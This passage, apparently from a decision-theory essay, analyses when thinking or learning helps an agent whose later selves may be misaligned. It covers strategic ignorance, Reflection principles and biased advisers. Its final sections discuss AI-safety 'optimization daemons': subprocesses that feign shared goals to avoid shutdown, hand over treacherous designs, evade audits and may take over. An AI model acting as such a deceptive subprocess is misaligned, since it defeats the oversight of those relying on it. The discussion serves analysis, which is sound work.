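Suppose θ is now 0.7. If the agent learns nothing more, the later self abstains and the earlier self gets 0. Now suppose the agent can think about a clue that will move θ to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. At 0.9 the later self still abstains. At 0.5 it consumes, which gives the earlier self −0.5, so thinking about the clue lowers the earlier self's expected payoff from 0 to −0.25.

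Thinking the matter through to the end helps, even though a little thinking hurts. The agent then learns whether the harm will follow. There is a 30 per cent chance that it won't, in which case the later self consumes, with the earlier self's full approval, for a value of 1. Otherwise the later self abstains. Complete knowledge therefore gains 0.3 on average.

Before starting, an agent in this position should consider how likely it is to finish. If it is certain to reach the clue and has a probability c of going on to the full answer, starting is worth 0.3c − 0.25(1 − c). This is positive only if c is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. If the agent has already seen a reassuring clue, it should go on, because stopping at 0.5 is worth −0.5 and the full answer is worth 0.5.

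In the last column of the table, the value falls steadily as θ rises, drops below zero at 1/3 and jumps back to zero at 2/3. Ignorance is useful only when the agent's present beliefs already restrain the later self, as they do above the jump. A clue hurts when it might move the agent's belief from just above the jump to somewhere below it, removing that protection. An agent that already puts θ at 0.5 has no such protection to lose, and a clue that moved its estimate to 0.3 or 0.7 would raise the earlier self's expected value from −0.5 to 0.05.

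### Why refusing to learn can suit every self

In the example above, the later self would happily look at the clue because it is about to act, trusts itself to use what it learns, and can only gain by its own standards. The earlier self can protect itself only if the later self has no chance to look. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) describes selves that refuse free information even though it is always available.

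In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, a person whose preferences are inconsistent over time decides whether to consume a good that affects their future welfare by an unknown amount. The person can learn about the amount by taking free samples. Carrillo and Mariotti treat the person's successive selves as players in a game and, like the economist Robert Strotz in 1956, assume that no self can bind its successors. They look for equilibria in which each self does what is best for it, given its current beliefs and what its successors will do. In some of these equilibria, selves with certain beliefs stop sampling and act on what they know, which they call *strategic ignorance*. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium of this kind is strictly better for all the selves than the one in which the person learns everything.

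A self about to act refuses free information because its successors will inherit whatever it learns. This refusal can sustain itself if the temptation in the example recurs. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of another day after each one, so each self expects nine more on average, and any harm comes only after the last day. The risk of harm from each act of consumption is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, and a self can look for free to learn which. A self that hasn't looked puts the risk at 0.7 and abstains, so if no self ever looks, every self gets a payoff of 0.

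If today's self looks and finds that the risk is 0.5, it consumes, which it values at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The chance of this is 1/2, so the expected gain today is 0.125. But all its successors will then consume too, and today's self values each of those acts at half of 1 − 1.5, or −0.25. Over nine expected days, and with the same 1/2 chance, the expected loss is 9 × 0.25 × 1/2 = 1.125. Looking would therefore leave today's self worse off by 1, so it doesn't look.

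This works only if each self expects its successors to decline as well. A self that expects tomorrow's self to look gains nothing by declining, so it looks today and gains the 0.125. Everyone looking is therefore also an equilibrium, in which each self can expect −1 instead of 0. Declining also fails if the last day is known. The last self has no successors, so it looks. The self before it expects this and looks too, and so on back to the first day.

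In these models, a person who learns everything knows the exact risk but not whether harm will follow. The earlier and later selves still disagree when the risk is known to be 0.5, so learning everything can be worse than learning nothing, although it was best in the one-day example. Whether it helps depends on whether the thinking ends in an answer on which the two selves agree.

One problem with judging misalignment by the earlier self's goals is that the later self might have better ones. Carrillo and Mariotti's result also avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide whose goals should count if every self prefers the equilibrium with less learning.

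### Choosing which question to settle

An agent may have better options than learning everything or nothing. Mariotti and colleagues ask what an adviser who knows the risk should tell a present-biased person to serve that person's initial goals. The adviser has to be truthful, in the sense that the person knows how the messages depend on the risk and updates correctly.

Their main example uses the same β and the same harm of 3, but the person can consume on both of two days. The self on the first day would rather consume on both days than on neither if the risk is below 1/2. But on each day, the self consumes if it puts the risk below 2/3. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. A person who learns nothing puts it at 0.7 on average and abstains, which is worth 0. A person who learns the exact risk consumes whenever it is below 2/3, and the harmful cases between 1/2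 and 2/3 bring the average value down to about −0.04. A person who learns only whether the risk is above 1/2 does better than either. If it is above 1/2, they put it at 0.75 on average, so they abstain. If it is below, they consume, which raises the average value over all cases to 0.025.

Mariotti and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of risks, some warning with a single cutoff is at least as good as any other scheme. The earlier self can't always have the cutoff it would like. If β is 0.4 and the risk can be anything from 0 to 1, the earlier self would want a warning at any risk above about 0.58. But a warning given in all those cases would not be alarming enough to make the person abstain, so the best cutoff is about 0.67. People whose risk is between the two figures get no warning and consume, although their earlier selves would have wanted one.

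For an agent thinking alone, the lesson would be to stop once it knows whether the risk is above the cutoff, before learning by how much. This is hard because reasoning rarely yields a yes or no without the details behind it. Mariotti and colleagues add that setting the cutoff requires knowing precisely how present-biased the person is. They find that when people differ in their bias, the best single label usually resembles a traffic light, with a red warning that makes everyone abstain and a yellow one that makes only those with more self-control abstain.

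### Acting early to keep a later self from learning

The agent may be unable to stop its later self from learning, because the information will arrive anyway. Brocas and Carrillo (2000), in *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, show that it may then make an irreversible investment that it expects to lose money on, solely to prevent a later self from acquiring information and acting on it. The same reasoning applies to the two-plan example. If q is 0.6, the agent expects 10 − 12 = −2 from leaving the decision to a later self that knows the fact. If its only immediate option is worth −1, it should take that option, although it would turn it down if it trusted its later self.

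How much the later self would learn also matters. In *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Brocas and Carrillo consider an irreversible project with an uncertain immediate benefit and a delayed cost. If postponing the project would reveal a lot, the information has positive value even for an agent with inconsistent preferences. The agent then starts only projects whose benefits exceed their costs, as a consistent agent would. If waiting would reveal only a little, the information has negative value, for much the same reason as the clue in the example above.

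Brocas and Carrillo also find several equilibria in the investment problem. Whether the agent avoids loss-making investments depends on how confident it is that its later selves will act well. Two agents with the same preferences and information can therefore behave differently, one waiting and the other rushing, and each can be right about what its own later selves would do. In another case, where people learn about a good by consuming it, some abstain altogether because they can't count on stopping at a moderate amount, even though moderate consumption would be better for them.

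Information can be harmful even when it isn't about the temptation. Kuehn and Wambach's *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information* starts with people who refuse free genetic tests even though nobody else would see the results. In their model, people with inconsistent preferences hold themselves to their plans with strategies that the paper calls will. News of a serious illness might make those strategies collapse, so a person who relies on them can have reason not to take the test.

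### Do people avoid information to control themselves?

People decline free information for many reasons, so declining it is weak evidence of self-discipline. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* (Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues) distinguishes people who would rather not know something from people who would rather not use it. A reader who avoids the last page of a murder mystery doesn't want to know who did it. Carrillo and Mariotti's agent doesn't mind knowing, but expects to use the knowledge badly. *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice* (Brown and Walasek) gives the example of someone who avoids learning how enjoyable cocaine is. If they learned it was very enjoyable, they would want to take it now and quit later, but they expect they wouldn't quit.

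In *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2013), Thunström, Nordström and colleagues tested whether people avoid information about how a choice will affect them later. They invited people in the Stockholm area to fill in a survey over lunch, and 148 came. Participants could choose chicken with bulgur or roast beef with glass noodles. They knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which, and a focus group had been unable to tell. Each participant rated how good the meals looked and picked one. The experimenters then told a control group of 55 which meal was which. The other 93 had to take one of two folded sheets, knowing that one gave the calories and the other didn't. Everyone could then switch meals, and the experimenters weighed the leftovers to calculate how much each person had eaten.

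Of the 93 people given the choice, 54 (58 per cent) took the sheet without the information. To find out whether this affected how much people ate, Thunström and colleagues looked at those who had initially picked the 900-calorie meal.

| People who first picked the 900-calorie meal | Number | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, all informed | 36 | 558 |
| Had the choice, took the information | 27 | 546 |
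| Had the choice, declined it | 29 | 798 |

The results suggest that the calorie information would have mattered to the people who declined it. People given the choice ate 676 calories on average, while the control group ate 558. If those who declined simply didn't care about calories and would have eaten as much had they known, the two averages should have been close, because the control group should have contained a similar share of such people. If the groups were comparable, those who declined would have eaten about 570 calories had the experimenters told them, some 230 fewer than they did. That figure is rough because the groups are small.

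In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, people stay ignorant so that they will consume less, but here those who stayed ignorant consumed more. In Thunström and colleagues' model, which explains this by guilt, a person who knowingly overeats feels guilty, and ignorance serves as an excuse that reduces the guilt. On this account, the self about to eat declined the information, whereas an earlier self that wanted a light lunch would have wanted the later self to look at it.

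The experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that people use ignorance as self-discipline. Ignorance can restrain people only if their present beliefs are alarming enough to make them abstain, and these participants had been told that lunch was provided and had no reason to think their chosen meal was the richer one. The evidence that present bias led people to decline the information is also weak. Thunström and colleagues estimated each person's β from hypothetical choices between sums of money at different dates, and the average was almost exactly 1, which means no bias. Greater present bias predicted declining the information only when the analysis excluded five people with extreme estimates.

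Other motives could produce the same behaviour. *Strategic ignorance of health risk* proposes that people may avoid information about a risk, even if they don't lack self-control, to keep believing it is small and worry less. *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas* gives further evidence for the idea that ignorance works as an excuse, from choices that affect other people. In its two experiments, many participants looked up how others would fare only after they had made the ethical choice, and some were willing to pay not to know.

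## When the later self's reasoning is distorted or steered

A later self can share all the earlier self's goals and still choose badly because something has gone wrong with its reasoning. The agent then has to decide how far to defer to an opinion it does not hold yet. Bas van Fraassen proposed that it should defer completely. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* states his Reflection principle as

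P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r,

where P gives the agent's present probabilities and P_new the ones it will have later. This is in essence the Strong Reflection Principle, which suffices for Good's theorem, but van Fraassen meant it as a requirement on every rational agent.

### Opinions one expects to hold for bad reasons

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. David Christensen's counterexample shows how such bets work and why most philosophers find the principle implausible. In it, you have just taken a drug that you know will make you 99 per cent sure, in an hour, that you can fly. Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent sure already. If you sensibly put the chance at 1 per cent, a bookmaker can pay you €1 for a ticket that pays €100 if you can fly, then sell it back to you in an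 hour for €99. You will think each price fair at the time, but you will lose €98 whether or not you can fly.

Becoming sure an hour early that you can fly would prevent this loss, but so would leaving your wallet with a friend. In a reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that their examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) argues that some Dutch books expose incoherence, while others expose only what Briggs calls self-doubt, which is less blameworthy. On this view, a person who distrusts the beliefs that a drug is about to produce is merely self-doubting.

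Briggs also works out when Reflection does apply. An agent should obey it only if it is certain that it will conditionalize, and that the evidence it conditionalizes on will be true. Few agents can be certain of that, so Briggs derives a second principle for those who are nearly certain, and shows that they should come close to obeying Reflection. A simplified version takes one line of algebra. Suppose that, if the agent ends up r sure of H, there is a chance d that distorted reasoning got it there, and that H then has probability s. If sound reasoning would deserve full deference, the agent's present probability for H, on the supposition that it will be r sure, should be

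(1 − d)r + ds.

This value differs from r by at most d, so an agent that sees a 2 per cent chance of distortion should defer to r to within two percentage points. For the person who has taken the drug, d is 1, so the value is just s.

### How good the later self has to be

Reflection also fails for later selves that reason well but aren't sure that they do. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, describes three engineers who have the same complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 50 per cent sure that it is, Mil 70 per cent and Hiedi 90 per cent. They know that at least one of them has responded correctly to the evidence, but not which. Mil was inclined to be more doubtful, but went up to 70 per cent out of respect for Hiedi. Suppose Mil learns that 70 per cent was the right response. Under Reflection, she should stay at 70 per cent. But she has also learned that Hiedi was wrong,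 so she no longer has a reason to move towards Hiedi's view, and in Dorst's model she should drop to 60 per cent.

Dorst's alternative replaces "exactly" with "at least":

P(H | P_new(H) ≥ t) ≥ t.

He calls the principle Trust, and its full version applies the same requirement to probabilities conditional on any further proposition. Trust concerns what the earlier self believes about the later self's opinions, whereas trust as used so far concerns whether the earlier self would change how the later self chooses. Mil can satisfy Trust. If she learns that the right response was *at least* 70 per cent, she rules out only Lois's opinion, and her own confidence goes up.

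The principle is attractive because of its link to decisions. Dorst set out to show that an agent satisfies Trust exactly when it would rather let the better-informed opinion guide any decision than choose by its present probabilities. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found that this is true only in a special class of cases. They give an example with three possibilities, to which the agent assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so the agent expects it to lose 0.26. The expert's probabilities depend on which possibility is actual, but the bet looks worth taking to the expert in every case. The agent therefore satisfies Trust but would still lose on average by letting this expert decide.

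Dorst and colleagues repair the principle by applying it to quantities as well as claims. If the agent supposes that the expert's estimate of any quantity, such as the value of an act, is at least t, its own estimate on that supposition should be at least t too. They prove that this stronger principle, Total Trust, holds exactly when the agent would let the expert make any decision on its behalf.

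Total Trust allows the later self to be quite imperfect. In the two-plan example, suppose the later self will be 90 per cent sure of the claim if it is true, and 80 per cent sure that it is false if it is false. Reflection fails, because the earlier self would become completely sure of the claim on hearing that the later self was 90 per cent sure. Yet the later self always picks the right plan, so thinking yields the full 10.

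If the pattern is reversed, so that the later self is always 80 per cent sure of the wrong answer, letting it choose yields −10, while doing the opposite of what it recommends yields 10. This later self still satisfies New Reflection, a principle proposed by Adam Elga, under which the agent should adopt the opinion that the expert *would* have if it learned what its own opinion was. That is because a later self who knew that its opinions were always wrong could work out the truth on learning which one it held. Dorst and colleagues conclude that New Reflection is too weak to count as deference. For an agent wondering whether to think, the example shows that a later opinion can be very informative and still lead to bad decisions if the agent acts on it.

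### Thinking that can only raise confidence

Sometimes the agent can predict the direction of the distortion. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das calls a way of updating biased towards a claim if the agent is certain that updating this way will raise its confidence in the claim. An agent with such a bias violates the Weak Reflection Principle, and Das proves that there is some decision it should make before it learns anything.

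The two-plan example can be such a decision, because a plan beats the safe act only if the agent is more than 60 per cent sure of it. Suppose the agent is undecided now but knows that another hour of thinking will leave it more than 60 per cent sure of plan A. If it thinks for that hour, it will take plan A, which is worth 0 by its present probabilities, while the safe act is worth 2.

Drugs and wishful thinking easily produce this pattern. Das argues that it can also happen to someone who conditionalizes only on truths. In one example, you are about to look at a wall and smell it. You are 99 per cent sure that it is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5 per cent chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You know that nobody has used both the light and the perfume.

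Das assumes that your evidence is what you really perceive, even if you can't tell real perception from a convincing fake. So under the red light, your evidence is only that the wall is sandalwood. That rules out the perfume trick and raises your confidence that the wall is red sandalwood to about 99.5 per cent. If the perfume is the trick, your evidence is only that the wall is red, and your confidence rises by the same amount. If there is no trick, it rises to 100 per cent. Suppose you can choose between 0.9925 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before you enter the room, you prefer the certain payoff, because the bet has an expected value of 0.99. Afterwards you will prefer the bet in every case, so going in costs you 0.0025 on average.

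The example has the same structure as the coloured handkerchief, where each answer was true but the possible answers overlapped. It depends on a contested view of evidence. Someone who thinks you learn only how the wall looks and smells will deny that your confidence should change, since you knew beforehand how it would look and smell. The contested view and conditionalization are together incompatible with the rule that free evidence is always worth having, and Das takes this conflict seriously because he finds both attractive. The practical warning holds whoever is right. A person who expects an evening with the arguments to make her surer of her plan, *whatever* the arguments turn out to be, already knows that something is wrong with how she will weigh them.

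### Following a conclusion or treating it as evidence

An agent that expects its reasoning to be distorted has options besides following that reasoning and not reasoning at all. In the two-plan example, suppose that thinking leads to the right plan only 55 per cent of the time but leaves the later self 95 per cent sure of its choice. The later self values its chosen plan at 9 and takes it. The earlier self values following this conclusion at only 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1, which is less than the 2 it would get from the safe option.

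The agent can instead treat the conclusion as evidence. It has learned that its reasoning, which is right 55 per cent of the time, favoured plan A. That makes plan A worth 1, so the agent takes the safe act and gets 2. Here thinking neither helps nor harms. The comparison for other levels of accuracy follows.

| Chance that the conclusion is right | Follow it | Treat it as evidence |
|---|---|---|
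| 0.20 | −6 | 6 |
| 0.40 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |

Following the later self's conclusion beats acting at once only if that conclusion is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Treating the conclusion as evidence never does worse than acting at once, and it can help even when the reasoning is usually wrong, because the agent can then take the other plan.

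The later self's overconfidence does damage only because the threshold for taking its favoured plan lies between the plan's actual chance of success, 55 per cent, and the 95 per cent it believes. The threshold lies in that range when the safe act is worth between 1 and 9. If the safe act were worth 0.5, the threshold would be 52.5 per cent, and the later self would be right to take the plan whichever figure it believed. If the safe act were worth 9.5, the later self would choose the safe act even if it were 95 per cent sure of the plan.

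A later self can therefore be somewhat overconfident and still be worth following. Suppose the safe act is worth 5, so a plan is better only if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Half the time, the later self ends up certain and is right. The other half, it ends up 80 per cent sure but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Following the later self yields 7 on average, against 5 for acting now. Treating its conclusion as evidence yields 7.5, because the agent takes the safe act whenever the later self is only 80 per cent sure. This later self fails Reflection on the question, but the agent would still let it make any decision that depends only on that question. Dorst and colleagues point out that such limited deference is common. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

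Treating a conclusion as evidence is harder than the arithmetic makes it look, because someone has to judge how much to discount it. The sleepless worrier can leave that to her morning self, who may remember how earlier conclusions of this kind turned out. If she has to answer before dawn, she must discount the conclusion with the same mind that reached it. That can work if the distortion doesn't affect her knowledge of herself, so that she can still think "I am sure of this, but at this hour I am usually wrong." It would fail if a drug convinced people both that they could fly and that the drug had worn off, because they would see no reason to discount their conclusion.

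The agent may also be unsure whether the distortion will occur. Let d be the probability that it does, and suppose that sound reasoning is right 95 per cent of the time. If distorted reasoning is right 55 per cent of the time, following the later reasoning yields 9 − 8d, which beats the safe act unless d is above 7/8. If distorted reasoning always picks the wrong plan, following it yields 9 − 19d, and the limit falls to 7/19, or about 37 per cent. The agent can therefore tolerate a large chance that its later reasoning will be little better than a coin toss, but a much smaller chance that something will steer it to the wrong plan.

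### Listening to someone with an interest

Advice from someone with a stake in the outcome is an everyday example of steering. Suppose an adviser knows whether the claim in the two-plan example is true and wants you to choose plan A. The adviser always recommends A when it is right. When B is right, the adviser still recommends A with probability b, and otherwise admits that B is better.

| b | You know b and allow for it | You believe whatever the adviser says |
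|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

At b = 0.8, A is only 56 per cent likely to be right when the adviser recommends it, so if you know b you take the safe act. You still gain from listening, because one time in ten the adviser correctly recommends B. At b = 1 the adviser always recommends A, so you learn nothing and take the 2 you would have taken anyway.

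A receiver with a correct model of the sender never loses on average by listening, however biased the sender is. The recommendation is an event like any other, with a certain probability if A is right and another if B is. You can conditionalize on the fact that the adviser made it, and you remain free to do what you would have done without it. These are the conditions of Good's theorem, so the worst that bias can do is make the advice worthless. (They also require that listening changes nothing else. It might, if being known to listen invites threats.)

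The most obvious way to lose is to have a wrong model of the adviser. Too much trust lowers your payoff by up to 2 in the table, and too much suspicion can lower it by more. If you are sure that an honest adviser always lies, you will do the opposite of what it says and get −10.

It is especially easy to form a wrong model of your own search. Suppose ten considerations bear on whether plan A or plan B is right, and each independently favours the right one with probability 0.6. If you looked at three at random and all favoured A, you should be 77 per cent sure of A. But suppose you went through all ten looking for three that favour A. You would find them 99 per cent of the time if A were right and 83 per cent of the time if B were, so finding them should leave you only 54 per cent sure. If you forget how you found them, you will value plan A at about 5.4, take it, and get about 0.9 on average,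 even if all three arguments are good and nobody has lied to you.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show how a receiver can build such doubts into its model. The receiver has an official account σ of how likely each message is in each state of the world, and a rival account ρ of what the messages would look like if the official account were false. It then updates as if the true account were

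τσ + (1 − τ)ρ,

where τ is its degree of trust. In their example, a text message asks for money. From a family member in need, such a message has probability 2/3, and from one not in need, 1/3. From an acquaintance the figures are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is the same, so a completely trusting reader would draw the same conclusion from both. A scammer, however, asks for money in any case. With a 1 per cent chance of a scam and even odds beforehand that the sender is in need, the family member's message raises the probability of need to 66 per cent, while the acquaintance's leaves it at about 50.

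The same reasoning applies to an agent's own surprising conclusions. If sound thinking would hardly ever lead an agent to conclude that it should stake everything on plan A tonight, and faulty thinking might lead it to conclude anything, then reaching that conclusion is mostly a sign of faulty thinking. This holds even if the argument looks as strong as those the agent usually accepts.

A limited ability to check arguments is another source of harm. A reader with unlimited time would find the flaw in a 200-page argument for plan A. A reader who can read only the summary may still be safe if she knows how often such arguments are flawed. But estimating that also requires reasoning, and a sender who knows what she can check will put the flaw in a part she can't.

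Messages can also affect the receiver without going through its judgement. They can frighten or exhaust it, or give it a craving, as the dessert menu did. Interpreting such a message correctly doesn't protect the receiver, because reading it does the damage. The agent can protect itself only by deciding beforehand not to read it.

### Searches that acquire aims of their own

An adviser has interests because they are a person, but it is less obvious how a computation that an agent starts for its own purposes could come to have any. *Optimization daemons*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, describes one way this might happen. A search keeps whatever scores well and discards the rest. If its candidates include programs complex enough to plan, some may score well because they pursue a goal. The search selects programs by their results, so it can't distinguish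 a program that pursues the intended goal from one whose goal merely leads to the same results during the search. Arbital calls the second kind of program a daemon.

Arbital's example is natural selection, which optimized DNA for copying itself and eventually produced brains that pursue goals such as food, sex and status. For a long time, pursuing those goals led to more copies. Then people began to accumulate and share ideas, their circumstances changed quickly, and the connection weakened, with contraception as one result. This conflict arose without design or foresight.

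Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it, or against one another, *subsystem alignment*. The sub-agent that cared only about stairs was a mild case. In another of their examples, a sub-agent that cares only about money offers plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world. A subprocess with a different aim has a reason to pretend to share the agent's aim, since the agent would otherwise shut it down. This is true whether the agent started the subprocess on purpose or a search produced it by accident. Such a subprocess is more like the biased adviser than the sleepless worrier, whose errors don't adapt to her attempts to catch them.

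How often this happens is unclear. Evolution produced brains only after billions of years of search, and plenty of powerful computations show no sign of it. The human visual system solves very hard problems and has never appeared to want anything for itself. Arbital lists four conditions, any one of which would prevent the problem:

- The search is too weak to produce a daemon.
- The space it searches is too restricted to contain one.
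- The agent understands the danger well enough to avoid creating other reasoners.
- Every reasoner it creates shares all its goals and safeguards.

A weak or restricted search will also miss good solutions, so an agent that limits its search for safety will get worse answers. The remaining conditions require the agent to be good at recognizing the problem, and that is the ability a limited agent has most reason to doubt.

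### Can an agent learn what its subprocesses know?

Jessica Taylor, in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, argues that an ideal agent would have nothing to fear from daemons. In Taylor's example, an agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens may be better at designing rockets and may have their own reasons to supply one that works, but they could also load it with robots that serve their purposes. Taylor finds the agent's position strange because the aliens exist only as a computation it is running, so it is unclear why thinking about aliens who think about rockets would teach it more about rockets than thinking about rockets directly.

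She makes this precise with a hash function, which scrambles a string of symbols so thoroughly that the only known way to find an input with a desired output is trial and error. A design is a string of zeros and ones. It works if its scrambled form begins with 100 zeros, and its first digit determines whether it is treacherous. The simulated engineer knows two working designs, one harmless and one treacherous. The agent knows neither and would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find one. The engineer hands over the treacherous design. The agent checks that it works and accepts it, because it cares more about a working rocket than about avoiding treachery.

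The agent does badly only because the engineer knows something it doesn't. If the agent could observe what the engineer observes, it would ignore the message and pick the harmless design itself, and the engineer would have no influence. Taylor argues that since the agent runs the simulation, it should in principle be able to learn every logical fact the engineer knows. In the hash function example, the engineer has no shortcut either, so if the simulation found the designs, the agent's own hardware carried out the search.

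Suppose a working rocket is worth 10, no rocket is worth 0, and treachery subtracts 3. The engineer's message is then worth 7 to the agent, which is 3 less than it could get by reading the engineer's mind but 7 more than it would get without the simulation. The engineer's separate aim lowers the value of thinking without making it negative, just as an adviser's bias lowers the value of advice to someone who allows for it. If treachery subtracted 15, the agent could inspect the first digit, reject the design and be no worse off. The treachery could do harm only if the agent couldn't see it and didn't expect it.

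The result also depends on the order of events. Taylor assumes that agents consider only what their choices cause, so the agent accepts the treacherous design once the engineer has handed it over. If the engineer knew that the agent would reject any treacherous design, and still wanted the rocket to fly, it would have a reason to hand over the harmless one.

The weak point of Taylor's argument is the step from running a computation to knowing what it has found. A computer that simulates an engineer neuron by neuron holds the harmless design somewhere in its memory, but perhaps as a pattern across billions of numbers that the agent can't interpret. Taylor acknowledges that existing methods for logical uncertainty have this difficulty. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues sets its probabilities through a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical claims. Some programs find a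 fact before the market's prices reflect it, and the algorithm can learn that fact only from their bets. It may be possible to design a method that updates on everything it computes. Taylor thinks this could fail if simulating agents with other goals were the most efficient way to discover certain facts, and those facts could be learned only from what the agents chose to reveal.

One commenter on Taylor's post suspects that an agent could extract the information, but only by running less efficiently. The agent might use a fast method that it only partly understands because one it fully understands would take exponentially longer. Extracting all the information in the fast method could take about as long as running the slow one, which would remove the reason for using the fast method.

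In *Open question*, Paul Christiano considers a simpler version of the problem, whether the smallest possible circuit for a task can contain a daemon. A daemon inside a predictor has its own purposes and must work out whether predicting well serves them. If the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could skip this deliberation and simply predict well, so the smallest circuit wouldn't contain the daemon. Christiano leaves the question open, and thinks a proof that the smallest circuit can contain a daemon would be even more interesting than a proof that it can't. A proof that it can't would give a real agent only limited reassurance, because a real agent uses the first adequate method it finds, which is rarely the smallest.

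### The cost of defence

Taylor later decided that her argument probably doesn't hold in every case. She came to expect that a maximally efficient agent will contain daemons and use some of its resources to defend itself against them, much as an animal maintains an immune system. In her rough picture, an agent pursues its goal through layers of subgoals, and at each layer a part may end up with a corrupted goal.

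The two-plan example shows why an efficient agent might tolerate this. Let s be the probability that a subprocess steers the agent to the wrong plan, so thinking yields 10 − 20s on average, as before. The agent can also audit the search, which lowers its payoff by 1, catches 80 per cent of steered searches, and never flags an unsteered one. When an audit catches steering, the agent takes the safe act and gets 2 instead of −10, so the average net gain from auditing is 12 × 0.8 × s − 1.

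| Chance of steering, s | Think without an audit | Think with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.8 |

At s = 0.5, the agent should think only if it can audit, since thinking without an audit is worse than the safe option's value of 2. At s = 0.05, it should skip the audit and accept the risk. The audit is worthwhile only if s is above about 0.1. An agent that wanted to eliminate the risk would do worse, by its own standards, than one that tolerated some of it. This supports Taylor's later view over her earlier one for any agent whose computations use up resources. The earlier argument remains correct for an agent that can interpret its subprocesses without using any.

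Defence may slow thinking more as the thinking becomes more complex. Taylor compares an agent to a society in which the world guards against nations, nations against cities, cities against individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells. If the work at each level consists of work at the level below, and precautions make every level take 10 per cent longer, ten levels take 2.6 times as long. She isn't sure the comparison is realistic. If it is, better defences would add more than a fixed percentage to thinking time, and they would slow the agent most on hard problems that need many levels of subgoals.

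Taylor also gives a reason to think that defence can't be hopelessly inefficient, using the example of cancer in whales. Cancer can take over a whale, but it can't then feed itself, and anything that could live as a whale would need its own protection against cancer. Likewise, a daemon that takes over an agent has to guard against daemons of its own. Unless the takeovers go on forever, they end with an agent that has effective defences, so it must be possible to be both well defended and efficient. Taylor admits the argument is informal. One reply was that the takeovers might go on forever, with each sophisticated agent losing as much to its own daemons as it gains by overtaking others. Even if Taylor is right, the survivor may not share the original agent's goals, so the earlier self needs a defence that works before the first takeover.

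The audit figures and the whale argument both depend on the agent knowing roughly what it is defending against. Taylor describes an agent that cares only about events in an idealized computer but runs on a real one, whose memory an attacker can corrupt by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. The agent's defences would cover only attacks possible in the idealized computer. The 80 per cent detection rate has a similar weakness. It may be accurate for the first search the agent audits, but an agent that discards whatever fails and keeps searching until something passes is also selecting for steering that the audit can't detect.

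## When reflection changes the agent's goals

An agent can audit a search because it knows what it wants to find. Thinking that changes what the agent wants is harder to audit, but sometimes the agent needs it. For example, a woman with a job offer may spend a week working out what she wants from a job and end up caring less about salary than she expected. She would probably say she had learned something about herself, but she might say the same if a recruiter had spent the week flattering her into wanting a grander title.

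A change of goals is a *corruption* if it leaves the later self misaligned, and a *correction* if the later self now chooses as the earlier self would have chosen with the same knowledge. It is hard to decide what counts as knowledge. For someone considering a job offer, the length of the commute counts, and so does the fact that the job would bore her by March, although that is a fact about her. "Titles matter to me" is less clear. It might describe something she had always wanted without noticing, or a desire the recruiter created, and she may be unable to tell which by introspection.

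### Refining what one wants

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to gain by clarifying its values before it acts. The theorem is about agents who don't know how to reconcile the things they value and need to reflect. London and Mohseni cite Dewey and Tufts, who in 1936 distinguished people with this problem from those who can't make themselves act on their judgement and need strength of will.

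In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees only two options, to divide the orange or to fight over it. Then they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange gives each of them everything they care about.

The model uses a version of decision theory, due to Jeffrey and Bolker, in which acts are propositions that the agent can always split into more specific ones. To *refine* an act A is to notice two ways of doing it and put both on the list of options in place of A. Beforehand, the agent doesn't know how it will rate the two versions, but it has beliefs about that. Write u₁ and u₂ for the utilities it will give them, and q for the probability it will then give to the first version, supposing that it does A. The theorem has four conditions, besides the assumption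 that refining is free:

- The agent's present rating of A is the rating it expects to give A after refining: U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
- There is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
- q is strictly between 0 and 1.
- No other act looks better than A at present.

The proof is short. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it if the numbers differ and both have some weight. So

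E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U(A).

Before refining, the agent's best option was worth U(A). Afterward, the agent can choose the better version, so its best option is worth at least the left side on average.

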